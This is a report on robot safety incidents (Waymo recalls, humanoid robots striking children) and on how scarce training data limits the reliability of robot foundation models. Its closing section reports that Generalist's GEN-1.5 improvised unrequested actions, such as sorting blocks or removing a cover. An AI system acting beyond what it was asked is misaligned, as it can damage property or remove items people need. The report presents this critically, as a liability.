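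California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesman cited the workers, vehicles and equipment inside construction zones and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. The company says there were no injuries or collisions.

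On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed freeway lanes. Waymo had not found a permanent remedy by the end of the month, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

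It is unclear from the press accounts whether a trained model or a hand-written rule caused either problem. But the collision at the junction resembles one part of the Cruise crash. In both, a person who mattered to the car's next move dropped out of its view, and the car continued without accounting for them.

Waymo's record also suggests that one update may not be enough to repair a whole fleet. The November update did not keep cars out of closed lanes. Waymo had also released an update in late 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known violations came after it, according to Claims Journal. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school bus update had failed. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, have also opened investigations after a Waymo car struck a child near a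 school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

### Humanoids at public shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in a botanical garden in Urumqi, in north-western China. The robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, weighs more than 30 kilograms and was performing a programmed kung-fu routine. According to *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), the organisers said the boy had no serious injuries and did not need to go to hospital. In March, another humanoid hit a child in the face during a dance show, also without causing serious injury.

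The robot seems to have kicked as part of its routine while the child was standing too close. If so, the layout of the show caused the accident, much as the organisation of the work did at Ford in 1979. A barrier a few metres from the robot would probably have prevented it. A better model might also have prevented it, but only if the robot had been using a model to detect people and adjust its movements.

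Performances and other displays account for a large share of humanoid deployments, so it isn't surprising that these incidents happened at shows. People also tend to film shows, and both incidents attracted attention because someone filmed them. If a robot knocks somebody over in a private kitchen, there may be no video and no public record.

### How the gaps distort the picture

Most of the gaps in the injury records make robots look safer than they are. Ohio's figures leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and may include some of the heaviest users of robots. Injured workers sometimes don't file claims because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. Most counts also leave out near misses. Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that comparison would not include the times its cars drove into closed lanes, because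 nobody was hit.

Some of the distortion exaggerates the danger. Ohio's total includes strained backs and injuries from robots that were switched off, so it overstates how often a robot's movements hurt people. Viral videos probably make humanoids seem more dangerous than they are, because people rarely share footage of a show where the robot stays clear of the audience.

The lack of exposure data is harder to correct for. Calculating a harm rate requires the number of hours people spend near working robots, which neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues had. Factory robots have mostly worked in cages, so their low death toll partly reflects how rarely people come within reach. Over half the deaths in Layne's count happened during maintenance, when people have to get close. A household robot would spend much of its time within reach of people, so judging it by the factory record would understate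 its risk.

Differences in reporting rules also make comparisons between machines unreliable. Cruise had to send NHTSA reports one, ten and 30 days after its crash. US employers must report severe injuries to the workplace safety regulator, including any a humanoid might cause to an employee. A humanoid in a home or at a show may not be covered by a similar rule. Driverless cars could therefore look more dangerous than humanoids because their operators have to report more. Mandatory reporting also helps only if the company gives a full account, and Cruise at first did not.

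It is also hard to tell from existing records whether an error by a learned model caused an accident. An Ohio claim describes the accident in one to three sentences. If a robot foundation model misjudged the position of a worker's hand, the entry might read "robot arm struck employee", as it would for a worn joint or a programming mistake. Investigators could identify the role of the learned prediction in the Cruise crash because they had the car's sensor data and analysed it in an 86-page report. Without that kind of inquiry, the records will understate how often trained models cause accidents.

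Few accidents so far are known to involve robot foundation models, but few robots run them. In a hypothetical example, if robots running these models seriously injured someone once every million hours of work, a fleet of 500 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would cause about one serious injury a year. That injury could easily go unnoticed among other workplace accidents.

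## How much robot training data exists

In August 2025, the largest reported dataset for training robots held about a year of recordings. By late 2026, several companies had collections of about a million hours, or 114 years. Most of the new hours show people using their hands without a robot, so how much the shortage has eased is debatable.

### What a training example has to contain

Text already contains the answers that a language model needs for training. Software can take the sentence "careful, the cup is hot", hide the last word and have the model predict it. Potter explains that one passage yields many examples this way, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of good, accessible text.

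A training example for a robot has to pair what the sensors measured with the motion made at that moment. A photograph of a cup records no motion. A cooking video shows the cup moving, but it doesn't record the angle of each joint or how hard the fingers squeezed. People wrote billions of web pages for purposes other than training AI, but hardly anyone had a reason to record joint angles on that scale until they wanted to train robots.

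Even a complete recording suits some robots better than others. Gasgoo's *After 1 Million Hours, Why Are Robots Still "Hungry"?* (2026) points out that one robot may have a two-finger gripper and another a five-finger hand, and that robots also differ in size, strength and how often they receive commands. While the word "cup" is the same for every language model, a command that closes one robot's gripper gently around a cup might make another robot crush it.

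### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) compared the data used to train large vision-language models with the data available for robots by converting both amounts into time.

Ken Goldberg measures robot data by the hours people spent operating the robots, and text and image data by the hours a person would need to read or view it. The idea of measuring text and images this way came from Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Goldberg explains the calculation in A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast interview by an automation trade association. He estimates that a book takes about two hours to read, and that the training data for Qwen, a family of models from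 the Chinese company Alibaba, would take 1.2 billion hours. He treats 10,000 hours as a year, which gives 120,000 years, and rounds this to 100,000. A calendar year has only 8,760 hours, so the unrounded figure is about 137,000 years. The result also depends on the assumed reading speed. Two hours is fast for a whole book, and at six hours per book the same text would take three times as many years.

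Physical Intelligence collected some 10,000 hours of robot data, equal to about one year of continuous operation, in less than a year because many people operated robots in shifts. When the company started, the largest public robot dataset held about 3,800 hours, mostly from static laboratory scenes, according to a summary of one of its talks by AI Engineer (2025).

Goldberg concludes that, at current rates of collection, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset is 100,000 years away. This assumes developers will never collect more than about one year of data per year, and he told A3 that he doesn't expect the wait to be that long. The figure is best read as the ratio between two amounts of data in 2025.

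### Larger collections since 2025

Collection sped up within months. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* also reports that the company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, as much as Physical Intelligence had collected in total. By April 2026, Generalist had over 500,000 hours.

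Other companies followed. Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours from handheld grippers and more than 7,200 hours from real robots in homes. The Chinese company Riemann trained a model on 232,000 hours and aims to reach a million by the end of 2026, according to 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026). Dyna Robotics announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person video of people. Gasgoo reports another million hours from Maniformer, a data company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot. NVIDIA also has a million hours and has released a tenth of them, according to O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026).

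| Company and date | Hours | Calendar years | What the recordings show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, by 2025 | 10,000 | 1.1 | Robots under human control |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | People wearing recording devices |
| Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | 100,000 | 11 | People using handheld grippers |
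| Xiaomi, July 2026 | over 7,200 | 0.8 | Robots in homes |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | over 1 million | 114 | First-person video of people |
| Maniformer, August 2026 | 1 million | 114 | People using recording devices |
| NVIDIA, November 2026 | 1 million | 114 | First-person video with head and hand tracking |

Goldberg's figure for the text, 100,000 years, equals 876 million hours. That is about 1,750 times Generalist's 500,000 hours (about 57 years) and 876 times a collection of a million hours. If all these hours count equally, the ratio has fallen about a hundredfold since Goldberg's editorial. But at 10,000 hours a week, one company would need nearly 1,700 years to collect the rest.

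Yao Maoqing, an AgiBot partner who also runs Maniformer, gave a smaller estimate at a Shanghai forum in July 2026. He said the industry may need about 100 million hours of data before a robot can follow open-ended instructions and do common household or work tasks out of the box, as reported by 董 (2026) in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. That is about 11,400 years, a ninth of Goldberg's figure but still 100 times the largest collections in the table. Gasgoo treats it as an industry judgment, because nobody has worked out how much data such a robot needs. Maniformer also sells data, so Yao has an interest in a high number. But his estimate is for robots that succeed at common tasks 70–80% of the time, and a robot working near children would presumably have to do better.

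### What an hour is worth

An hour of robot motion can contain less new information than an hour of reading. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 15,000 words in an hour, and each sentence usually adds something new. A robot that records ten measurements a second collects 36,000 in an hour, but many can be nearly identical, such as those taken while it holds a cup under a tap.

The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* tries to allow for this by counting only one useful token per camera frame. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years of nonstop recording to match the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, an older language model. The post multiplies this by about ten, to roughly 70,000 years, because no robot works all the time or records something useful every second. That is close to Goldberg's number, but it depends on the guess of one useful token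 per frame. With ten, the estimate would be about 7,000 years.

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years measures the data used to train a language model, and nobody has shown that a robot needs as much. A robot could need less because a VLA usually starts from a model already trained on that kind of data. Goldberg expects it to need more, and says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that training a robot is much more complex than training a language model.

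Repetition also makes the totals hard to compare. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, builds parcel-sorting machines. These had recorded 22 years of work when he wrote that the largest dataset of teleoperated recordings held about one year. Counting Ambi's data would have cut his gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 4,500. He had good reason to leave it out, because a robot learns little about washing cups from 22 years of sorting parcels. The same problem affects the newer collections to a lesser degree. Maniformer's million hours cover more than 500 types of task, an average of at most 2,000 hours per type, and how much the later hours add depends on how much the objects and rooms vary.

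Generalist says that the quality and diversity of training data matter more than the amount, but its published evidence is fairly weak. The company compares models trained on eight datasets without giving the datasets' sizes, and the best and worst models differ by less than 5% in how accurately they predict the next action. The claim is still plausible, because a model would learn more from one example of dishwashing in an unfamiliar kitchen than from a hundredth identical example.

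Companies also differ in which hours they count. Goldberg assumes that eight hours of teleoperation produce eight hours of data. According to Gasgoo, a vice president of JD Technology, part of the Chinese retailer JD, recalled that an eight-hour shift might produce only one usable hour of data. Physical Intelligence's 10,000 hours included only successful attempts, so its operators must have worked longer.

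The largest disagreement is over whether recordings of people count as robot data. Generalist's first announcement compared its 270,000 hours with existing robotics datasets, but the company later explained that its base models had learned without any robot data. If only hours on real robots count, the gap is much wider. A Beijing training centre with more than 150 robots had delivered nearly 30,000 hours by September 2026, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026). Goldberg's 876 million hours are about 29,000 times that total. If any video counts, the gap shrinks to a factor of about three, because Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, or about 307 million hours.

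How much an hour of recording helps train a robot depends on what it captures. A recording of a person can teach a robot where to put its gripper, but not how its own motors respond.

### Recording robots and people

Teleoperation captures the most information, because the recording comes from the robot itself, but every hour of recording requires an hour of a robot's and an operator's time. Yao says collecting tens of thousands of hours could take thousands of robots six months. This looks too pessimistic even at JD's poor yield, since 1,000 robots each producing one usable hour a day would collect about 180,000 hours in that time. Still, Xiaomi collected nearly 14 times as many hours with handheld grippers as with its own robots.

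Teleoperation also loses some of the operator's skill. Operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, and they work with a delay and a poor view, so they move more slowly and less fluidly than normal. Danfei Xu, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, told the Shanghai forum that teleoperation can miss important details of tasks such as kneading dough, pinching a thin sheet or opening a door with an elbow.

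Wearable and handheld recorders let people collect training data without a robot. Generalist's workers wear pincers that record small hand movements and images while they do manual tasks, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The workers can feel the object, move at normal speed, and go into thousands of homes and workplaces without bringing a robot. The pincers are also like a robot's gripper, so their recorded motion is easier to transfer to a robot than that of a bare hand.

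Recordings from handheld grippers leave out the rest of the robot. A person can twist an elbow to get the gripper behind a tap where a robot arm wouldn't fit, and the recording doesn't show whether the robot's motors could produce the same motion. Xiaomi's model therefore first learns a wide range of movements from the handheld grippers, then learns from real robots how to make those movements with a robot arm.

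Ordinary video of people is even cheaper to collect. More than 500 contributors to *Open-AoE* recorded about 2,000 hours on smartphones. *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of manual labour, averaging about seven hours per worker, which implies about 14,000 workers. Such collections can show far more kitchens, tools and habits than recordings of robots in a single room.

But a flat image doesn't directly give the position of each finger in space. Goldberg wrote in 2025 that he didn't expect computer vision to recover these motions precisely in the foreseeable future. Some collectors have avoided the problem by measuring the hands while they film. *EgoDex* used Apple's Vision Pro headset to record 829 hours of video along with the three-dimensional positions of hands and fingers, and NVIDIA's collection also tracks head and hands. Developers can then convert the path of a hand into a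 path for a gripper. Dyna instead trains a world-action model on the video itself and needs no recorded actions for this stage.

Tracking still doesn't record force. O'Shei notes that video of people lacks data on touch, the torque at each joint and the limits of a particular robot's motors. A robot helping an old man out of a chair has to hold his arm with the right force, which a camera doesn't measure. Genesis AI, another robotics company, uses gloves with touch sensors to record some of this missing touch data.

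Xu's team has collected about 20,000 hours of first-person recordings. He thinks people are in effect one kind of robot, but he says human data can't directly replace robot data because people and robots differ in viewpoint, joints and how they make contact with things. *EgoScale* (2026) supports this. Its model was trained on 20,854 hours of human video and then, more briefly, on matched human and robot recordings before it controlled a dexterous robot.

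### Why simulation suits walking better than handling objects

Simulation means training a robot in software that calculates how objects move. The main cost is computing, and many copies of the robot can practise at once, faster than real time. Skild AI trained a model on more than 140 years (about 1.2 million hours) of simulated football before it played on real robots, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). That is more hours than some of the largest collections of human recordings contain. Every simulated hour comes with a complete record of exact measurements and motor commands, but the simulated movements may not match how real robots and objects move.

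Goldberg says that simulated training works well for flying, walking and backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Walking is easier to simulate because the robot's body is mostly rigid parts of known mass, and its feet touch the ground in only a few places. If the real floor is half a millimetre lower than the simulated one, the robot can correct for it at the next step. Developers can also vary the slope and slipperiness of the simulated ground, so the model learns to cope with a range of floors.

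Picking up a cup depends much more on contact. Suppose a gripper holds the cup between two fingers, and each presses with force *N*. If *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *mg* the cup's weight, the cup stays up only if

2*μN* ≥ *mg*

A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the simulation sets the friction coefficient *μ* at 0.5, each finger of a two-finger gripper has to press with at least 2.9 newtons, and a model might learn to use 3.5. If the real cup is wet and *μ* is only 0.3, each finger needs 4.9 newtons, so a robot using 3.5 drops the cup. Training with a range of friction values would encourage a firmer grip, but a grip firm enough to hold every wet mug may break a wine glass.

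Small errors in position also matter. If each millimetre of squeezing adds 10 newtons, a half-millimetre error changes the force by 5 newtons, which is more than the entire grip force in this example. Real objects also bend slightly, and their friction changes with small variations in the surface. These effects are hard to measure, so a simulation can look realistic and still get the forces wrong. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance in the real world the sim-to-real gap.

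The gap is smaller when shape matters more than touch. Ambi used simulation to train a machine that stacks parcels tightly, a task that depends largely on which box fits where. Simulated examples can also supplement real ones. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* cites an experiment that used 1,000 simulated demonstrations for every ten real ones. The post's own estimate assumes a more cautious ratio of ten simulated demonstrations to one real one, because simulation is good only for certain things.

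Simulation is useful for safety because a robot can spill boiling water on a simulated child thousands of times without hurting anyone. No other source of data can deliberately supply such examples at scale. But simulating injuries from gripping or pressing too hard requires accurate contact forces, which simulators model least well.

### Data from robots at work

Robots that already do useful jobs can record data while they work, and customers pay for that work. Ambi's machines collected their 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. The company first kept the records partly for maintenance, and when Goldberg spoke to A3, the company had used only about 1% of them to train a large model. Waymo's cars also collect data during ordinary rides. These recordings contain real objects and surroundings, and they come from the same robots that do the work.

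Robot training data lacks variety. More than four million industrial robot arms were working in factories in 2023, but most repeat the same few movements in the same place, and companies save little of the data the robots record. Robots that did many jobs in many homes would produce much better training data, but developers need that data before they can build such robots. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and expanding from there.

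Working robots also provide useful recordings of mistakes. Dyna's chief scientist, Ma Yecheng, told the Shanghai forum that the most valuable recordings show a robot going wrong, recovering and finishing the task. If a robot's training data never shows a cup starting to slip, the robot has no example of how to save it, and a dataset that keeps only successful attempts may contain few such moments.

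## How scarce data limits reliability

A robot that learned to wash dishes from recordings of white mugs may drop a clear glass. Robots that rely on cameras often get the position of transparent objects wrong, and the recordings had no examples of how to handle them. Roboticists call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is used.

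Homes vary so much that some shift is unavoidable. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists factors such as the camera's viewpoint, the wording of the instruction, the starting positions of the robot and the objects, and the height of the table. Ten such factors with five possible values each would allow nearly ten million combinations. A model therefore has to handle most situations by relying on similar ones in its training data. A model trained on many white mugs can usually handle a blue one, but it is less reliable when the recordings contain nothing similar, which happens more often with a small dataset.

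### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, the robot's own mistakes can also cause distribution shift. The demonstrations show only the situations that a skilled operator got into. If the model moves the gripper a centimetre too far left, the next camera image may show a situation missing from the demonstrations. The model then has no example to copy, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

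Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the model picks a wrong action with probability *ε* in situations like those in the demonstrations. In the worst case, one mistake takes the robot so far off course that it gets every later step wrong too. A mistake at the first step then leads to *T* wrong actions, a mistake at the second leads to *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong actions is at most

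*ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2 ≤ *εT*²

If *ε* is one in 10,000, the bound *εT*² is one wrong action for a 100-step task and 100 for a 1,000-step task. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the longer task would have 0.1 wrong actions on average. A robot that chooses ten actions a second completes 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

We know less about how often robots come close to this worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no learning algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that fairly ordinary assumptions can be enough to avoid it. The growth can be linear if a single model chooses the action at every step and training scores the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the total reward at stake is also fixed,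 the error need not grow with the task's length. In the paper's experiment with a simulated walking robot, longer walks did not make the imitation worse.

Robots have a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A language model can choose the same word as the expert, but a robot model's joint angle will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine naturally settles after a disturbance. The proof covers models whose output is always the same for a given input and changes smoothly as the input changes. Simple training on squared error, as described at the start of this report, tends to produce such a model.

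Action chunking and diffusion policies both helped in their simulations. In action chunking, the model predicts several actions and the robot carries them all out before the model predicts again. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them into an action. Many robot models, including Xiaomi's, already use something similar, so the proof is better read as explaining why these techniques work than as predicting that current robots will go wildly off course. Simchowitz's and Ross's papers also both support including varied situations in the training data. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors stay limited if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, which is a reason to record operators starting from awkward positions.

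Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, deliberately collects the missing examples. Developers run the partly trained model, record the situations it gets into, and ask an expert for the right action in each one. They add these examples to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. This lowers the bound on the extra cost to *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the cost of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

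If the robot nudges a cup out of place, *u* is small because the expert can move it back, but if the robot smashes the cup, *u* can be as large as *T* because no expert can repair it. DAgger therefore helps least with mistakes that nobody can undo. It also requires letting a half-trained model make mistakes, which were harmless in the racing game and *Super Mario Bros.* where Ross and colleagues tested it.

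### Why long tasks fail more often

Long tasks fail more often than short ones, even if errors don't compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With 50 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.98% of the time.

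Recovering from errors makes the task much more reliable. If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step fails only once in 10,000 times, and the 50-step task succeeds 99.5% of the time. But a retry doesn't help if the first attempt did damage that can't be undone, such as breaking the cup.

### Too little data and missing events

*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) argues that more examples of the same thing make each of a robot's skills reliable, but that whether it can do a new task depends on how diverse its training data is.

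Rare events are a separate problem, because a dataset can be large and varied and still contain hardly any of them. If a glass cracks in the gripper once in 10,000 washes, a set of 1,000 recorded washes has only about a 10% chance of including even one crack. A set of 100,000 would include about ten, or 0.01% of the recordings. Training usually minimises the average error, so a model could handle all ten badly and still score almost as well as one that handled them correctly. Developers have to find rare examples before they can give them more weight.

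Cleaning the data can also remove useful examples. Xiaomi filters idle parts out of its robot recordings so that the model does not learn from uninformative data. This makes sense for most tasks, but an operator waiting for a child to move their hand also looks idle, and a filter that doesn't account for the reason for the pause would remove an example of caution.

Examples of harm are the scarcest training data, because nobody can let robots hurt people to collect them. Operators also try to avoid accidents during demonstrations. Recordings from wearable devices usually have no robot in them, so even a million hours might not show a person stepping into the path of a robot arm.

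A recording of an injury would also be of little use for plain imitation learning, because the model would learn to copy the movement that caused the injury. The model needs an example of the right response just before the injury, such as an operator stopping the arm as a hand comes near. Developers can stage such scenes with a dummy hand, but only for dangers they have thought of. Simulation can supply many more examples, but it has the weakness in contact forces described earlier.

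### What scale has achieved

Even so, larger datasets have made robots much more reliable at particular tasks. Generalist compared three versions of its system on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. One version had no pretraining, the broad first stage of learning before developers adapt a model to a robot and a task. The others were GEN-0, from November 2025, and GEN-1, from April 2026.

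| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist says GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. The best GEN-0 results had used more than 550 hours of task-specific data. GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), human guidance and new methods for running the model, so more pretraining data does not explain the whole improvement. Generalist also says that some tasks it tried did not reach a 99% success rate, and that others would need a higher rate to be useful.

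Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model from August 2026 that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration. A person records 3 to 12 seconds of the task, and the model keeps this recording in its 30-second memory while it controls the robot. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average without further training. After ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%. Generalist says skills learned from a demonstration in memory are more brittle than those learned through further training.

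Xiaomi tested how the amount of pretraining data affects robots' performance in unfamiliar homes. It pretrained the same model on different shares of about 20,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, then gave each version the same kind of robot training. The robots had to store shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. They had practised these tasks, but the homes and objects were new.

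| Pretraining data | Success rate in new homes |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

With all 20,000 hours of data, success also rose with model size, from 61% for the smallest model to 75% for the middle one and 79% for the largest. The last doubling of the data added only six percentage points, so the gains are getting smaller, but Xiaomi sees no sign that they are about to stop.

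Diminishing returns are what the usual mathematics of scaling would predict. Generalist found that its models' error in predicting the next action follows a power law,

*L*(*D*) = (*D*꜀/*D*)^*α*

where *L* is the error, *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*꜀ and *α* are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. If *α* were 0.2, for example, halving the error would take 32 times as much data. A company can use such a curve to plan how much to collect, but a lower prediction error does not say how often the robot will break something.

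### Tests in unfamiliar settings

Independent tests in 2026 gave much lower success rates than Generalist's 99%. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test station at the University of Texas at Dallas for about $1,050, including a small robot arm. They trained seven models on 50 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, then changed eight of the tasks, for instance by using a new colour or asking for a different number of repetitions. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts at the original versions of those eight tasks and 14 of 40 at the changed versions.

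Models handled new colours and shapes better than counting. When asked to shake a pepper pot a number of times not shown in the demonstrations, they often kept shaking it and never put it down. This suggests they had learned the shaking movement but not how to count, and more recordings of one and three shakes might not fix that.

Forty attempts is a small sample, but simulated tests show similar drops. *X2Real* (2026) tested four models, and all four did worse under unfamiliar conditions than under familiar ones. In RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's model completed 80.2% of single-skill tasks. It completed 57.1% of longer tasks of kinds it had trained on, but 32.1% of longer tasks that combined skills in new ways.

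*OpenRUA* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the new combinations are simply harder. It tested an AI agent that writes and revises control programs while the robot works, and the agent did about as well on the new combinations as on the familiar ones. RLDX-1, a model that learned its movements from demonstrations, did much worse on the new ones.

| Test | Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
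| Huang and colleagues, real arm | π0.5 | 55% | 35% |
| *X2Real*, simulation | wall-oss-preview | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| Xiaomi, simulated kitchens | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.1% | 32.1% |
| *OpenRUA*, simulated kitchens | RLDX-1 | 21.3% | 5.0% |

Current models fail at some tasks even after training on them. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) trained ten models on the benchmark's own data, then tested them on 18 real-world tasks with ten attempts at each. The best model, again π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts. It stacked bowls 60% of the time but failed all ten attempts to hang up mugs. Expert teleoperators controlling the same kinds of robots succeeded every time, so the robots were physically capable of the tasks. The experts were a demanding comparison, since they had helped collect the training data and each had more than 1,500 hours of practice.

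Newer models are improving on these scores. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that its model succeeded 33.6% of the time on a different set of 11 real tasks, compared with 12.7% for π0.5. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports a 37.3% success rate for its model on 120 simulated tasks that were new to the model. Four other general-purpose robot models scored between 7.2% and 36.8%.

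These results are compatible with Generalist's 99%, because Generalist adapted its model to each task and then measured how well it repeated that task. Chen's and Huang's teams did not test a Generalist model, so it is unclear how GEN-1 would have done. Together, the results suggest that a robot can be very reliable at a narrow job and still fail often when the job changes. The results also cover only success and partial progress, so the harm rate is unknown.

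### Whether data will solve robotics

Roboticists disagree about whether more data will be enough to make general-purpose robots reliable. Those who think it will point to language models, which kept improving as developers added data and computing power. They expect recordings of people to provide most of the early training and robots at work to supply the rest. Generalist titled one section of its GEN-0 announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

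In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that researchers in many areas of AI built their own knowledge into programs, but general methods that learned from large amounts of data later overtook them. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, accepts that the same will eventually happen in robotics but questions how soon. In an interview with UC Berkeley News, which The Robot Report published in September 2025, he said that he did not expect humanoid surgeons or butlers even within ten years.

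In the meantime, Goldberg wants to combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". A parcel robot might use a learned model to choose where to grip and conventional software to calculate the arm's path. Engineers can test, fix or replace each module separately, and can often guarantee how the conventional ones will behave. Goldberg argues that this makes robots reliable enough to sell now, so they can gather data while they work. His company Ambi Robotics does this, and he has heard that Waymo does too. He has a commercial interest in this approach, as Generalist does in large models.

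The two sides agree that more data helps and that working robots should supply much of it. They disagree about whether learned models can become reliable enough for paid work without the engineered modules. Measuring how quickly the failure rate in unfamiliar settings falls as the training data grows would settle this.

Xiaomi's experiment comes closest to measuring how scarce data limits reliability. Eight times as much pretraining data cut the failure rate in new homes from 47% to 25%. If the same relationship continued, reducing failures to 1% would take about 800 million hours of recordings. This estimate extrapolates far beyond two data points, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor, and bigger models or better training could make progress much faster. Still, it suggests that making a household robot reliable through pretraining data alone would take a huge amount of data.

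For narrow jobs, the evidence suggests that robots need less engineering than Goldberg thinks. If an hour of robot data is enough for a 99% success rate at folding boxes, a company may be able to deploy a learned model without building many engineered modules. The robots could then start gathering data in the way Goldberg recommends.

The agent in *OpenRUA* doesn't fit neatly on either side. A general AI model wrote its programs, so it depended on large amounts of data, but not on movements learned from robot demonstrations. When it knocked over a bottle, it detected the failure from the gap between the gripper's fingers and from camera images, reconstructed the fallen bottle's position, and planned a new grasp. If such agents become fast and reliable enough, robots may need less movement data than either side assumes.

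### Learning from deployed robots

A fleet of robots at work can provide examples that demonstrations leave out. Goldberg says that Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps, while Waymo's remote staff guide cars through unfamiliar situations. When a person takes over a stuck robot, the recording can show how to respond correctly to a situation that the robot's own model led to. DAgger relies on an expert to provide this kind of example.

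Robots can also learn from their own attempts, but only if they sometimes succeed. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, the original model completed only 0.4% of a set of long simulated tasks, so it would have received almost no reward to learn from. After practising on other tasks, it completed 39.0% of the long ones, and adding the long tasks to its training then raised this to 53.2%. A company that deploys a robot too early may therefore collect many failures and learn little from them.

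Collecting real examples of rare accidents can mean that people get hurt. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens once in 100,000 hours of work. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would have about 20 such accidents a year. If each one injures somebody, about 20 people are hurt every year to produce 20 training examples. Near misses are a much better source of data because robots can learn the same lesson from them without anyone being injured, but the robot or its operator has to detect them.

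### When improvisation is a problem

More training can also lead robots to do things that nobody asked for. GEN-1.5 learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, and when Generalist replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with the banana. In another test, it removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl. Models trained only to put one block in one bowl sometimes began sorting blocks by colour.

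This ability helps a robot cope with distribution shift, because the robot can reach its goal in a way no demonstration showed. But Generalist warns that improvised behaviour is "at times a liability", since what a robot should not do may matter more than what it should. A robot that tidies blocks without being asked might also tidy away someone's medicine. Generalist found that its models improvise more when they have had less training on a task, so the robots that need the fewest demonstrations may also be the hardest to predict.

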